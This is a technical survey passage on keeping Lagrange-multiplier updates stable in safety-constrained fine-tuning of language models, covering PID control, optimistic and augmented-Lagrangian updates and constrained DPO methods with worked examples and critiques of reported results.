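Few researchers have measured oscillation in language models, and there is more evidence from simulated navigation tasks. One of the clearest examples comes from red teaming, in which a model learns to write prompts that provoke unsafe responses from another model. *DiveR-CT* (2024) plots a safety cost and its multiplier during this training, with thresholds of −0.9, −0.7 and −0.5. Both curves move in waves, with the multiplier slightly behind the cost, as expected from a rule that accumulates violations. The strictest threshold produced the highest multipliers overall. A second constraint, against gibberish, produced smaller waves.

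According to the paper, the waves help red teaming but would normally be a problem where a safety limit has to hold consistently. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for the same kind of training, states that a badly chosen learning rate for the multiplier causes severe oscillation and makes fine-tuning unstable.

The evidence from models trained to be both helpful and harmless is more limited. Dai and colleagues report no repeated swings for Safe RLHF, and Ji and colleagues mention oscillation near the threshold but don't measure it.

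*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* tested the plain method on a seven-billion-parameter model with Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models. The plain method ended with worse safety scores than the paper's modified version. However, the researchers chose settings to make the plain method unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times what Dai and colleagues used in the first round, and the multiplier's step size of 0.5 was 12 to 50 times theirs. The test shows that plain updates can fail on a full-sized language model, but not how often they fail at ordinary settings.

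## Update rules that steady the multiplier

Most remedies for oscillation change how λ responds to a violation and leave the constraint as it is. Researchers have tested them mainly on simulated robots and small networks, although one group tried its rule on a seven-billion-parameter language model.

### PID control

Stooke and colleagues replaced the plain update with a PID controller, a standard engineering tool whose output depends on the current error, the sum of past errors and how fast the error is changing. (The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative.) After each round of training, their rule computes

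S ← max(0, S + violation)
rise = max(0, average cost − previous average cost)
λ = max(0, K_P·violation + K_I·S + K_D·rise)

S is the running sum of violations, and the developer chooses the constants K_P, K_I and K_D, known as gains. If K_P and K_D are zero, λ equals K_I·S, which is the plain rule with α = K_I.

The proportional term makes λ respond to changes in the violation as well as its size. With K_D = 0 and no values cut off at zero, each update changes λ by K_I·violation + K_P·(violation − previous violation). The table uses K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.1.

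| Previous violation | New violation | Change in λ, plain rule | Change in λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.020 | +0.120 |
| 2 | 1.9 | +0.019 | +0.009 |
| 2 | 1.5 | +0.015 | −0.035 |

In the last row, λ falls even though the cost is still above the threshold, whereas the plain rule would keep raising it.

Stooke and colleagues show that the policy under the plain rule behaves like a weight on a spring, and that the proportional term adds friction. In the two-response example without a KL penalty, let u = p − 0.25 and let η be the policy's step size. If we treat the updates as continuous, the motion follows

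u″ + 16ηK_P·u′ + 16ηK_I·u = 0

The middle term is the friction. It vanishes when K_P = 0, so nothing slows the swings. (The actual updates move in separate steps, which is why the plain spiral also grows.)

With the same starting values and step sizes as that spiral (p = 0.35, λ = 0.5, both step sizes 0.05), λ peaks at 0.617 on the eighth step under the plain rule. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.25 makes λ peak at 0.569 on the fifth step, while the cost is still 0.26 above the limit. By step 48, the plain rule has driven p to zero, whereas the rule with the proportional term has brought p and λ to within 0.001 of the solution. For these step sizes, K_P must be between about 0.052 and 1.2. The spiral still grows if K_P is smaller, and λ changes too much in response to each change in cost if it is larger.

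The derivative term raises λ when the cost is rising, even if the policy is still within the limit. It is zero when the cost is falling, so it never lowers the penalty in response to the policy becoming safer.

In 2020, Stooke and colleagues tested their controller on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals while avoiding hazards. The robots ranged from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. In one of the harder tasks, the plain rule made the cost oscillate at all four limits they tried, and setting K_P = 1 damped the oscillations. Without a proportional term, a large K_I also removed the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

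Another experiment varied K_I over several orders of magnitude in four tasks, with four runs per setting. Proportional control reduced the total violation during training in every task as long as K_I was below about 0.1. This is good evidence that the proportional term makes the method less sensitive to the choice of K_I, at least in simulated robotics.

*Saute RL* (2022) reports a less favourable result on simulated control tasks, where PID control performed about as well as the plain rule combined with TRPO, even after considerable tuning. In a simulated car task, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 with the plain rule, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 with the plain rule. The benefit of PID may therefore depend on how badly the plain rule oscillates in a given task.

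### Noise, momentum and tuning

A proportional term passes noise in the measured cost directly into λ. If the average cost of a batch has a standard error of 1 and K_P is 0.25, noise alone moves λ up and down by about 0.25. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms for this reason.

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, built the smoothing into the rule. Their version has no derivative term and applies the proportional gain to a moving average:

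smoothed violation ← ν·(smoothed violation) + (1 − ν)·violation

Setting ν = 0 gives no smoothing, while ν = 0.99 averages over roughly the last 100 updates. In one test, a small network had to give positive predictions at the same rate for ten demographic groups. The multipliers were unstable without smoothing. Training accuracy was 92.4% with ν = 0.99 and 89% with the plain rule, and the largest violation at the end was about 1.7% for both. An 80-step fine-tuning run would be too short for an average this long.

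The same analysis explains why momentum, a common way of speeding up neural network training, doesn't help. Momentum keeps λ moving in its recent direction. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to using a negative K_P with the smoothing described above, so λ rises more when the violation is shrinking and less when it is growing. In a small classification problem with a known solution, λ oscillated under the plain rule, momentum and Adam (the optimiser SafePO uses for λ), and only proportional-integral control reached the right multipliers.

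One update rule resets λ to zero as soon as the policy meets the constraint. This prevents overshoot, but a single batch with unusually low measured cost can remove the penalty while the true average cost is still too high. The rule is therefore a poor choice when harmfulness scores are estimated from a small sample.

When an image classifier (ResNet-18) was limited to 30% of the weights in each layer, the plain rule overshot by 5 to 28 percentage points, depending on the layer. With K_P = 8, every layer ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. An even larger K_P made λ fall too early, so the network exceeded the limit. The suggested tuning procedure is to start with a large K_P and then try several values of K_I around a step size that works for the plain rule.

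Like α, the gains depend on the units of the reward and the cost. To correct for this, Stooke and colleagues multiplied the cost gradient by the size of the reward gradient divided by the size of the cost gradient, so that reward and cost have equal influence on the policy at λ = 1. When they multiplied all rewards by 0.1 or 10, the learning curves were nearly identical. On a large language model, this would probably require computing the reward and cost gradients separately, which adds computation to each step.

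### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods predict the next gradient and use the prediction in the current step. The version in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* keeps a stored policy and a stored multiplier, and repeats four steps:

1. Take a trial step from the stored policy, using the previous trial multiplier.
2. Take a trial step from the stored multiplier, using the cost of the previous trial policy.
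3. Return to the stored policy and update it using the new trial multiplier.
4. Return to the stored multiplier and update it using the new trial policy's cost.

For ordinary gradient steps that don't run into a limit, the trial values follow a simpler rule. Each moves by its step size times

2·(current gradient) − (previous gradient)

An optimistic multiplier update extends the latest change in the violation by one step. If the violation falls from 2 to 1.5, the update uses 1. This adds α·violation + α·(violation − previous violation) to the multiplier, which, as Sohrabi and colleagues point out, is proportional-integral control with K_P = K_I = α. The full optimistic algorithm differs because it also uses a prediction to update the policy.

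In the two-response example without a KL penalty, with u = p − 0.25 and v = λ − 0.5, the optimistic rule is

u ← u − 4η(2v − previous v)
v ← v + 4η(2u − previous u)

The table shows results from rerunning the spiral with η = 0.05. Both runs start at p = 0.35 and λ = 0.5. The first optimistic step is the same as a plain step because there is no earlier gradient. Distance is √(u² + v²).

| Step | p, plain | λ, plain | Distance, plain | p, optimistic | λ, optimistic | Distance, optimistic |
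|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.350 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.520 | 0.102 | 0.350 | 0.520 | 0.102 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.540 | 0.104 | 0.342 | 0.540 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 0.249 | 0.617 | 0.117 | 0.243 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| 16 | 0.113 | 0.498 | 0.137 | 0.177 | 0.489 | 0.074 |
| 32 | 0.437 | 0.506 | 0.187 | 0.300 | 0.516 | 0.053 |
| 48 | 0.000 | 0.487 | 0.250 | 0.216 | 0.484 | 0.038 |

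The optimistic run still circles the solution, but each turn takes about 31 steps and nearly halves its distance from the solution. It converges as long as η is below about 0.144. With a larger η, the prediction overshoots and the run moves outward again.

### What the last-iterate theorem guarantees

The paper's main theorem concerns the idealised case in which the algorithm can set the probability of every response directly. It makes three assumptions:

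- Some policy meets every constraint with room to spare.
- No reward or cost score exceeds a fixed size R_max.
- The reference model gives every possible response a probability of at least some positive number p_min.

With suitable step sizes, the theorem then bounds the distance from the solution after t iterations:

KL(best policy ‖ stored policy) + (best λ − stored λ)² ≤ C·ρ^(t−1)

C is a constant and ρ is less than one, so the bound shrinks by the same factor at every iteration. Unlike the usual guarantees, this bound applies to the last policy.

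However, the steps may have to be small. The theorem's example settings use η = 3·√m·R_max for both updates, where m is the number of constraints and a larger η means a smaller step. Each policy step closes a fraction β/(β + η) of the gap between the policy's current log-odds and the best log-odds for the current λ. With one constraint, scores of up to 10 and β = 0.1, each step closes about 0.3% of the gap.

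For a neural network, the policy step becomes a natural policy gradient step, which scales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the response probabilities. The corresponding result requires a permitted policy that the network can represent, log-probabilities that change smoothly with the parameters, and a limit on the average error in each policy update. It guarantees only that the last policy ends up near the solution, because the bound gains an extra term:

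2·(1 − ρ^t)/(1 − ρ) × (error per update)

The error per update depends on the accuracy of the policy step and on p_min. In a long run, the extra term approaches 2/(1 − ρ) times this error, which is 200 times the error if ρ = 0.99 and 2,000 times if ρ = 0.999. Slow convergence therefore also lets errors build up. Because p_min is extremely small for responses of several hundred tokens, the numerical bound may be uninformative for an actual language model.

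The assumption about errors covers sampling and numerical approximation, but it may not cover the difference between updating a network's parameters and updating the response probabilities directly. The paper shows that the two updates match when every response has its own parameters, but in a language model, responses share parameters.

### The optimistic rule on a language model

In the paper's small experiment with two responses, the optimistic method converged with step sizes of 0.6, while the plain method failed. The Alpaca-7B test departed further from the theorem. Its policy took ordinary clipped PPO steps, and the paper describes the prediction only for the multiplier, whose logarithm moved by 2·(current gradient) − (previous gradient).

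This was in effect a test of proportional-integral control on ln λ. Whether predicting λ alone is enough for convergence can depend on the order of the updates. In the two-response spiral, the distance shrinks by about 2% per step if the second update uses the new value from the first. If both updates use old values, the distance grows by just under 0.1% per step. That growth is much slower than under the plain rule, but the method still doesn't converge.

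On Alpaca-7B, the optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept its reward competitive. It also scored better than the plain version on helpfulness and safety in the final evaluation. Those scores came from the same kind of reward and cost models that guided training, and the researchers had deliberately chosen step sizes that made the plain method unstable. The result makes it plausible that prediction allows larger steps on a full-sized model, but it gives less reason to expect an improvement over a plain run with well-chosen steps.

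### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, adds a quadratic penalty to the usual linear one. For a limit on the average cost, the policy maximises

E[r] − β·KL − [max(0, λ + c·violation)² − λ²]/(2c)

where c is a positive constant. When λ + c·violation is positive, the last term equals λ·violation + (c/2)·violation². Once the cost is more than λ/c below the threshold, the term stops changing, so the policy gains nothing by becoming still safer.

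In a training loop, the weight on each response's cost becomes max(0, λ + c·violation) instead of λ. The penalty on the policy therefore increases as soon as the violation grows, even before λ has risen. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) analyses a version in which λ itself follows the plain rule while this weight is positive.

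The quadratic term damps oscillation because it gives the objective curvature. In the two-response example without a KL penalty, every policy scores 1.5 on the plain Lagrangian when λ = 0.5, whereas the augmented objective, 1.5 − 8c·(p − 0.25)², has a single maximum at p = 0.25. The quadratic term also makes the best policy less sensitive to errors in λ. At λ = 0.4, always giving the harmful response maximises the plain Lagrangian, while p = 0.275 maximises the augmented one with c = 1.

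The classical algorithm trains the policy fully for the current λ and then adds c times the violation to λ. Starting from λ = 0 with c = 1, the best policy in this example has p = 0.375 and a violation of 0.5. One update therefore raises λ to 0.5, and the next policy is the solution. With c = 0.1, reaching the solution takes two updates, though a real language model would not behave this neatly.

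The added curvature also helps with some non-convex problems. In the earlier example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, no fixed weight on the constraint reaches the solution. With the right λ, the solution is a local minimum of the augmented Lagrangian if c is greater than (1 − ε²)^(−3/2), or about 1.54 for ε = 0.5. But this threshold depends on the solution, so a developer normally can't calculate it in advance. If c is much too large, the objective becomes very steep in directions that change the cost, and policy updates must be small to avoid instability.

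Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that the augmented Lagrangian and proportional-integral control are closely related, with c corresponding to K_P. If the constraint requires the cost to equal the threshold exactly, the two methods produce the same sequence of policies, given matching starting values. For a limit such as "average cost at most zero", the sequences can differ, but both methods converge to the same solutions when they start close enough to them. The convergence result assumes that any constraint that holds exactly at the solution has a positive multiplier. The equivalence also explains why a larger K_P damps oscillations more but eventually makes the policy's optimisation problem harder to solve.

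Proportional-integral control is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian only when the policy takes one step per multiplier update, but PPO often takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. Proportional-integral control holds λ fixed during those steps, so after the first one the policy is optimising the ordinary Lagrangian. An augmented Lagrangian would keep adjusting the penalty as the cost changed, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend it for this case. In fine-tuning, however, the developer would need a fresh or corrected estimate of the average cost after each step.

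The paper's experiments are synthetic. In a problem with one variable, the two methods followed identical paths, as the theorem predicts. In another test, increasing K_P on schedules adapted from the standard ones for c made convergence more stable. The mathematics is well established, but these tests do not show how well the method works with noisy costs from a language model.

### Bounding the multiplier with tanh or clipping

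Moskovitz and colleagues kept their multipliers between −1 and 1 with tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out near those two values. They constrained reward rather than harmfulness. The policy was supposed to reach the score beyond which a higher score no longer meant a better response, and the multiplier could become negative to push the score back down if it went past that point.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented this method with one reward model and replaced tanh with clipping, which sets any value outside the range to the nearest limit. The experiments used large batches and therefore few training steps. With tanh, the multiplier stayed high for too long after the policy met the constraint, and it was equally slow to rise when it was too low.

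The delay arises because z can keep growing while the multiplier, μ = tanh(z), barely changes. Suppose z has reached 3 and each update now lowers it by 0.1. The multiplier starts at 0.995 and takes 25 updates to fall to 0.5. If z had reached 5, this would take 45 updates. A clipped multiplier that starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 per update takes only five, however long the violation lasted. If the update uses the gradient through tanh, the delay is even longer because that gradient is close to zero near the limits of tanh. Capping z at a moderate value would shorten the delay while keeping the smooth curve.

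A limit of 1 is less restrictive for μ than it would be for λ, because Dai, Chen and colleagues weight the constraint by μ and the main objective by 1 − μ. In a harm-limited version, the policy would maximise (1 − μ)·r − μ·c, which is equivalent to setting λ = μ/(1 − μ). Every finite λ corresponds to some μ below 1; for example, λ = 0.775 corresponds to μ = 0.437. The limit on μ therefore doesn't exclude the right multiplier, as a ceiling on λ can, but at μ = 1 the main objective has no influence.

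The paper's explanation for preferring clipping to tanh is convincing, but it doesn't report a direct comparison of the two. A bound limits how far the multiplier can swing but doesn't damp the swings, and the clipped version still produced the most unstable response lengths of the methods compared.

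## Constrained fine-tuning without reinforcement learning

Better update rules damp the swings between the policy and the multiplier λ, but training still alternates between updating the two. Another group of methods removes this alternation or reduces it to a handful of updates. These methods use a formula for the best policy at a given λ. With it, a developer can calculate λ from samples before fine-tuning, and can fine-tune by ordinary supervised training on pairs of responses.

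### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

The two-response example already used the closed form for this policy. To derive it, take a single prompt and write s(y) for r − λ·c, the combined score of response y. The policy is then

π_λ(y) = ref(y)·exp(s(y)/β) / Z

Z, which makes the probabilities sum to one, is the average of exp(s/β) over the reference model's responses. Taking logarithms gives s(y) = β·log(π_λ(y)/ref(y)) + β·log Z. If we substitute this for the score in the penalised objective, then for any policy π

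E[s] − β·KL(π ‖ ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_λ)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π_λ, and the best value is β·log Z. Chittepu and colleagues prove the result this way in their paper on LARA. Averaging over prompts and putting the threshold back gives the dual function:

g(λ) = β·E[log E_ref[exp((r − λ·c)/β)]] + λ·τ

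The outer average is over prompts and the inner average is over the reference model's responses, so the formula does not involve the fine-tuned model. The formula is convex in λ because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is convex when the exponents are linear in λ.

In the two-response example with β = 1 and a threshold of zero, the formula becomes

g(λ) = ln[(e^(3 − 3λ) + e^(1 + λ))/2]

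Its slope is zero when 3·e^(3 − 3λ) = e^(1 + λ), which gives λ = (2 + ln 3)/4, or about 0.775, as before. The minimum is 1.369. The constrained solution has an average reward of 1.5 and a KL penalty of 0.131, so its objective is also 1.369, as a zero duality gap requires.

LARA's binary search finds the same minimum by checking whether the average cost at each λ it tries is above or below the threshold. The search below starts with λ between 0 and 2.

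| λ tried | Average cost | g(λ) | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.52 | 1.434 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | +1.00 | 1.500 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | +0.08 | 1.370 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | −0.27 | 1.383 | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 0.8125 | −0.11 | 1.371 | 0.75 to 0.8125 |

Two more tests narrow the range to between 0.766 and 0.781.

For a language model, the developer estimates the averages by sampling responses and scoring them once. The scores don't depend on λ, so trying another value of λ takes only arithmetic. The same sample also works for other thresholds and values of β.

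### Direct preference optimisation

The developer still has to train the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with labelled pairs of responses and needs neither a separate reward model nor PPO. It uses the formula in reverse. With λ = 0, the reward of a response equals β·log(π(y)/ref(y)) plus β·log Z, so every policy implies a reward for each response. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, in which log Z cancels. If annotators preferred response y₁ to response y₂, the loss is

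loss = −log σ(β·log(π(y₁)/ref(y₁)) − β·log(π(y₂)/ref(y₂)))

In the two-response example, the harmful response has a reward two points higher, so annotators judging helpfulness would prefer it 88% of the time. With β = 1, the DPO loss is smallest when the policy gives that response 88% of the time, the same result as RLHF without a constraint. DPO keeps only the policy and the reference model in memory and does not generate responses during training.

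A constraint makes DPO harder to apply because annotators have ranked responses for helpfulness and for harm, but not by the combined objective r − λ·c. Constrained versions of DPO differ mainly in how they make up for the missing rankings and how they obtain λ.

### Relabelling the pairs

One solution is to relabel the pairs using trained reward and cost models. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, score both responses in every pair and mark the one with the higher r − λ·c as preferred. DPO then trains the policy on the new labels. The algorithm measures the new policy's average cost, adjusts λ in proportion to the violation, and relabels the pairs for the next round. It finally returns the policy with the highest reward among those that met the cost threshold. This is still a primal-dual loop, but it updates the multiplier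 after a whole DPO run instead of a single PPO step.

The experiments started with Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Training ran for 15 rounds on 15,000 of the dataset's pairs, with a threshold of zero, a starting λ of 0.5 and a step size of 0.04. Each update used 4,000 responses to 1,000 prompts. Training fitted on a single 40-gigabyte processor because it used LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights.

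The multiplier settled at about 0.4. The reward and cost models that relabelled the training pairs also scored five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts, and the table gives the average scores.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | +10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness alone | 6.16 | +12.45 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
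| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |

At λ = 0.4, the average cost is just below the threshold, as it should be at the right multiplier. Beaver-v1 is the model that Dai and colleagues released after one round of Safe RLHF. Liu and colleagues present its lower reward as an advantage of their method, but they evaluated the released model, which was trained from Alpaca-7B rather than their own base model. Beaver-v1's average cost is also far below the threshold, which lowers its reward. Their model with λ = 1 is closer to Beaver-v1 in cost and still has 2.5 points more reward, though the different base model could account for some of that gap.

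The results also suggest that λ settled because the step size was well within the stable range. Between λ = 0.4 and λ = 1, the average cost falls by about 15 points per unit of λ, so with a step size of 0.04, each update removes about 60% of the remaining error in λ.

However, the implementation labels pairs differently from the theory. DPO on relabelled pairs matches RLHF with r − λ·c only if the labels are drawn at random, with each response winning with probability σ(its score − the other's score). In the two-response example with β = 1 and λ = 0.775, the safe response should win 75% of the time, and DPO would then reach the right policy, p = 0.25. Liu and colleagues save computation by always labelling the higher-scoring response as the winner. In the example, this would push p towards 1 for any λ below 0.5 and towards 0 for any λ above it, as if there were no KL penalty. With thousands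 of different pairs, the labels flip at different values of λ, so the average cost changes more gradually, but β no longer determines how far the policy moves from the reference model.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* raises two other objections. The first is that training a policy for every value of λ takes a lot of compute, when samples from the reference model could supply the same slope. The second is that the update does not stop λ from falling below zero, where it would reward harm. This would happen only if the most helpful policy were already safer than the threshold requires.

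### Calculating the multiplier once

The alternative in that paper is to minimise the dual function first and then train the policy once. The constraint is also slightly different, requiring the new model's average cost to be at least b lower than the reference model's. As with RAD, a misplaced zero point in the cost model therefore doesn't affect the constraint. But b sets the required improvement over the reference model rather than an absolute level of safety, so a developer who starts from a very harmful model needs a larger b.

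MoCAN, one of two versions the paper describes, uses reward and cost models to score responses sampled from the reference model, then finds λ by gradient descent on g. It then draws random preference labels with the probabilities implied by r − λ·c and runs DPO on them.

PeCAN works without score models. It trains one policy by DPO on the helpfulness labels and another on the safety labels, and uses the log-ratios between these policies and the reference model as scores. The margin constraint also requires the reference model's average safety score. With log-ratios as scores, this average is −β times the KL divergence from the reference model to the safety-trained policy, which can be estimated from the same samples. A last DPO run on the combined scores produces the final policy.

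The experiments used a reproduction of Alpaca-7B as the reference model and about 27,000 labelled training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. To find λ, the researchers sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They calculated λ for eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, trained a MoCAN model for each, and measured its improvement in safety on test prompts. The measured improvements were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly satisfied the constraints. This is good evidence that the calculation works for the scores it uses. But the predictions and measurements used the same cost model, so the match doesn't show that people would find the responses equally improved.

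GPT-4-turbo also compared each model's responses with the reference model's. In these comparisons, MoCAN had the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety of the methods tested, which included DPO on either kind of label alone and the released Beaver-v1. The comparison with Beaver-v1 is fairer here than in Liu and colleagues' paper, because both models started from the reproduced Alpaca-7B.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment* also proves that errors in the scores have a bounded effect. If the estimated difference in reward between two reference-model responses has a root-mean-square error of ε, the objective falls short by at most a constant times ε, and a similar bound holds for the safety constraint. The theorem assumes that the true solution also satisfies the constraint under the estimated cost model. Du and colleagues object that a developer can hardly verify this, since the true solution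 is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the one-shot method to several rounds and call the result CAID. According to Du and colleagues, CAID requires the same three trained models, and Zhang and colleagues' analysis does not cover errors from learning the reward and cost models.

### Helpfulness first, then safety

Stepwise alignment, or SACPO, which Wachi and colleagues proposed in 2024, does without reward and cost models and trains only two policies. It relies on a simple way of splitting the closed form:

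ref(y)·exp((r − λ·c)/β) = [ref(y)·exp(r/β)]·exp(−c/(β/λ))

Up to a constant, the bracketed expression is the policy that DPO produces from helpfulness labels. A developer can therefore train that policy first, then run DPO on the harm labels with it as the reference model and a KL weight of β/λ. In the two-response example with β = 1, training for helpfulness gives odds of about 7.4 to 1 in favour of the harmful response. Training for safety multiplies those odds by e^(−4λ). With λ = 0.775, the odds become 1 to 3, so the harmful response has probability p = 0.25.

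The developer has to choose λ beforehand. The released SACPO model has β = 0.1 and β/λ = 0.025, so its λ is 4. Du and colleagues point out that Wachi and colleagues' guarantee depends on the distance between the chosen λ and the right one, and that the method cannot reduce this distance.

Primal-dual DPO (PD-DPO), Du and colleagues' own method, also starts with a helpfulness-trained policy, π_r. To use the harm labels, they solve the closed form for the cost and insert it into the Bradley–Terry model. This leaves the unknown reward in the formula, which they replace with the log-ratio between π_r and the reference model. The original reference model then cancels. If annotators ranked y₁ as less harmful than y₂, what remains is

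loss = −log σ((β/λ)·[log(π(y₁)/π_r(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_r(y₂))])

For a fixed λ, this is the loss of the safety step in stepwise alignment. If the two methods use the same λ and β, differences in their results should come from the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate. PD-DPO mainly adds a way to adjust λ. In the theoretical version, people label sampled responses from the latest policy as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm estimates the average cost from these labels. It then applies the plain update to λ, with a ceiling, and trains the next policy.

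Du and colleagues prove that after K rounds, the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation are each bounded by a term proportional to 1/√K, plus errors that depend on the cost estimates and on how well the labelled pairs cover the possible responses. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all K rounds, so like other results about averages, it may not hold for the final policy. The error terms also grow with the number of possible prompts and responses, so the bound is of little use for a language model. In theory, a variant that collects new labels where coverage is poor removes the dependence on the original data, but the paper's experiments do not include it.

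Asking people about every new policy is expensive, so Du and colleagues trained models with fixed λ values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and made a separate adaptive version. The adaptive run started from the λ = 2 model and used an existing cost model to measure the violation. It updated ln λ with a step size of 0.5 and a ceiling of 10. Its 20 steps took less than an hour on four processors. As intended, the multiplier rose while the average cost was above the threshold and then fell.

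Du and colleagues report that the adaptive version performs much better than the fixed λ of 2 it started from, but their detailed scores don't fit this claim well. The table gives results on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, scored by Safe RLHF's released reward and cost models.

| Version | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 3 | −10.60 | 0.14 |
| Adaptive, threshold 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
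| Adaptive, threshold 1.495 | +3.05 | −9.96 |
| Adaptive, threshold 1.5 | +4.54 | −4.26 |
| Adaptive, threshold 1.6 | +5.63 | 1.66 |

At the researchers' chosen threshold of 1.495, the adaptive model is more harmful and less helpful than the model with a fixed λ of 3. Raising the threshold by only 0.005 increased the average reward by 5.7 points, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the threshold. (The average costs in the table can't be compared directly with the thresholds, because a different cost model measured the violation during training.) The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so its evidence for adapting λ is weak.

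The fixed versions performed more consistently. With λ between 2 and 4, they scored about as well on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts as P-SACPO, a variant of stepwise alignment, and better than the other methods except Beaver-v3, the final Safe RLHF model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, PD-DPO scored highest.

For these rankings, Du and colleagues evaluated the released versions of Beaver-v3, SACPO and P-SACPO, but retrained PeCAN and SafeDPO from published code. Beaver-v3 was trained with three rounds of newly collected labels, so data as well as reinforcement learning may have contributed to its lead. GPT-4's ratings did little to separate helpfulness from safety, because models it rated as safer also tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The researchers attribute this to the sensitive nature of the test questions.

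Another experiment varied the amount of helpfulness data used to train π_r. With λ = 3, using only 1% of the data (about 270 pairs) lowered the final average reward from 0.14 to −0.69 and the average cost from −10.6 to −12.1. The drop in reward is small for such a large cut in data, which could mean that the method needs few helpfulness labels or that the safety labels already dominate when λ is 3.

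### Swapping labels instead of weighting costs

SafeDPO (Kim et al., 2025) trains a single model and has no multiplier. According to Du and colleagues, it finds pairs in which the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, swaps the preference in those pairs, and then runs ordinary DPO.

In the two-response example, swapping means the safe response is always preferred, so DPO pushes the probability of the harmful response towards zero. This is closer to a limit on every response than on the average, and a developer who could accept p = 0.25 would lose reward. When both responses are unsafe, the pair keeps its helpfulness ranking, so training still favours the more helpful of the two harmful responses unless the model learns to refuse from other pairs.

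SafeDPO did poorly when Du and colleagues tested it. To start every method from the same model, they left out a supervised fine-tuning stage that SafeDPO's developers had included, so the results may understate what the full method can do.

The table summarises the methods. The entries on guarantees largely follow Du and colleagues' comparison, including for the papers of their competitors.

| Method | Models to train | How it sets λ | Guarantee for the resulting policy |
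|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained DPO | Reward, cost, final policy | Updates it after each DPO run | None |
| SACPO | Helpful policy, final policy | Developer chooses it | Depends on the error in λ |
| MoCAN | Reward, cost, final policy | Calculates it once | Close to optimal if the scores are accurate |
| PeCAN | Helpful policy, safe policy, final policy | Calculates it once | Same as MoCAN |
| CAID | Reward, cost, final policy | Updates it over several rounds | Depends on what the network can represent |
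| SafeDPO | Final policy | Has no λ | None |
| PD-DPO | Helpful policy, final policy | Fixed, or updated with a ceiling | Average over rounds, for the theoretical version |

The adaptive version of PD-DPO also needs a cost model, which Du and colleagues took from the Safe RLHF team instead of training their own.

### When the samples or the trained policy fall short

If λ is fixed before fine-tuning, the objective stays the same throughout training, so λ and the policy cannot keep shifting in response to each other. MoCAN and PeCAN use a fixed λ, but calculate it from the constraint instead of guessing. But nothing corrects λ later if the calculation was wrong or training produces a different policy from the one in the formula.

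The calculation can go wrong when the sample lacks the responses that the new policy should favour. Suppose a response scores one point higher than all the others and the reference model generates it once in 1,000 times. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies its relative weight by e^10, or about 22,000, so the best policy generates it 96% of the time. Yet a sample of 128 responses has an 88% chance of missing it. The estimated average cost would then be based only on responses that the best policy rarely generates.

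Chittepu and colleagues' tests of LARA show another limit. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, they calculated λ at several thresholds and then measured the average cost of the best of 20 sampled responses. LARA involves no fine-tuning, so errors in training a policy can't affect the results.

| Threshold | Calculated λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
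| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5 | no solution | – |

The measured cost was slightly below the threshold every time, so the calculation was accurate for this purpose. But reweighting a fixed set of responses can't bring the average cost below what it would be if the model always gave the safest response in the set to each prompt. As the threshold approaches that value, λ grows without limit, and at 17.37 the reward would hardly matter. A fine-tuned model might do better, since it can learn to refuse requests that the reference model almost never refuses. The sharp rise in λ still gives the developer a useful warning before training.

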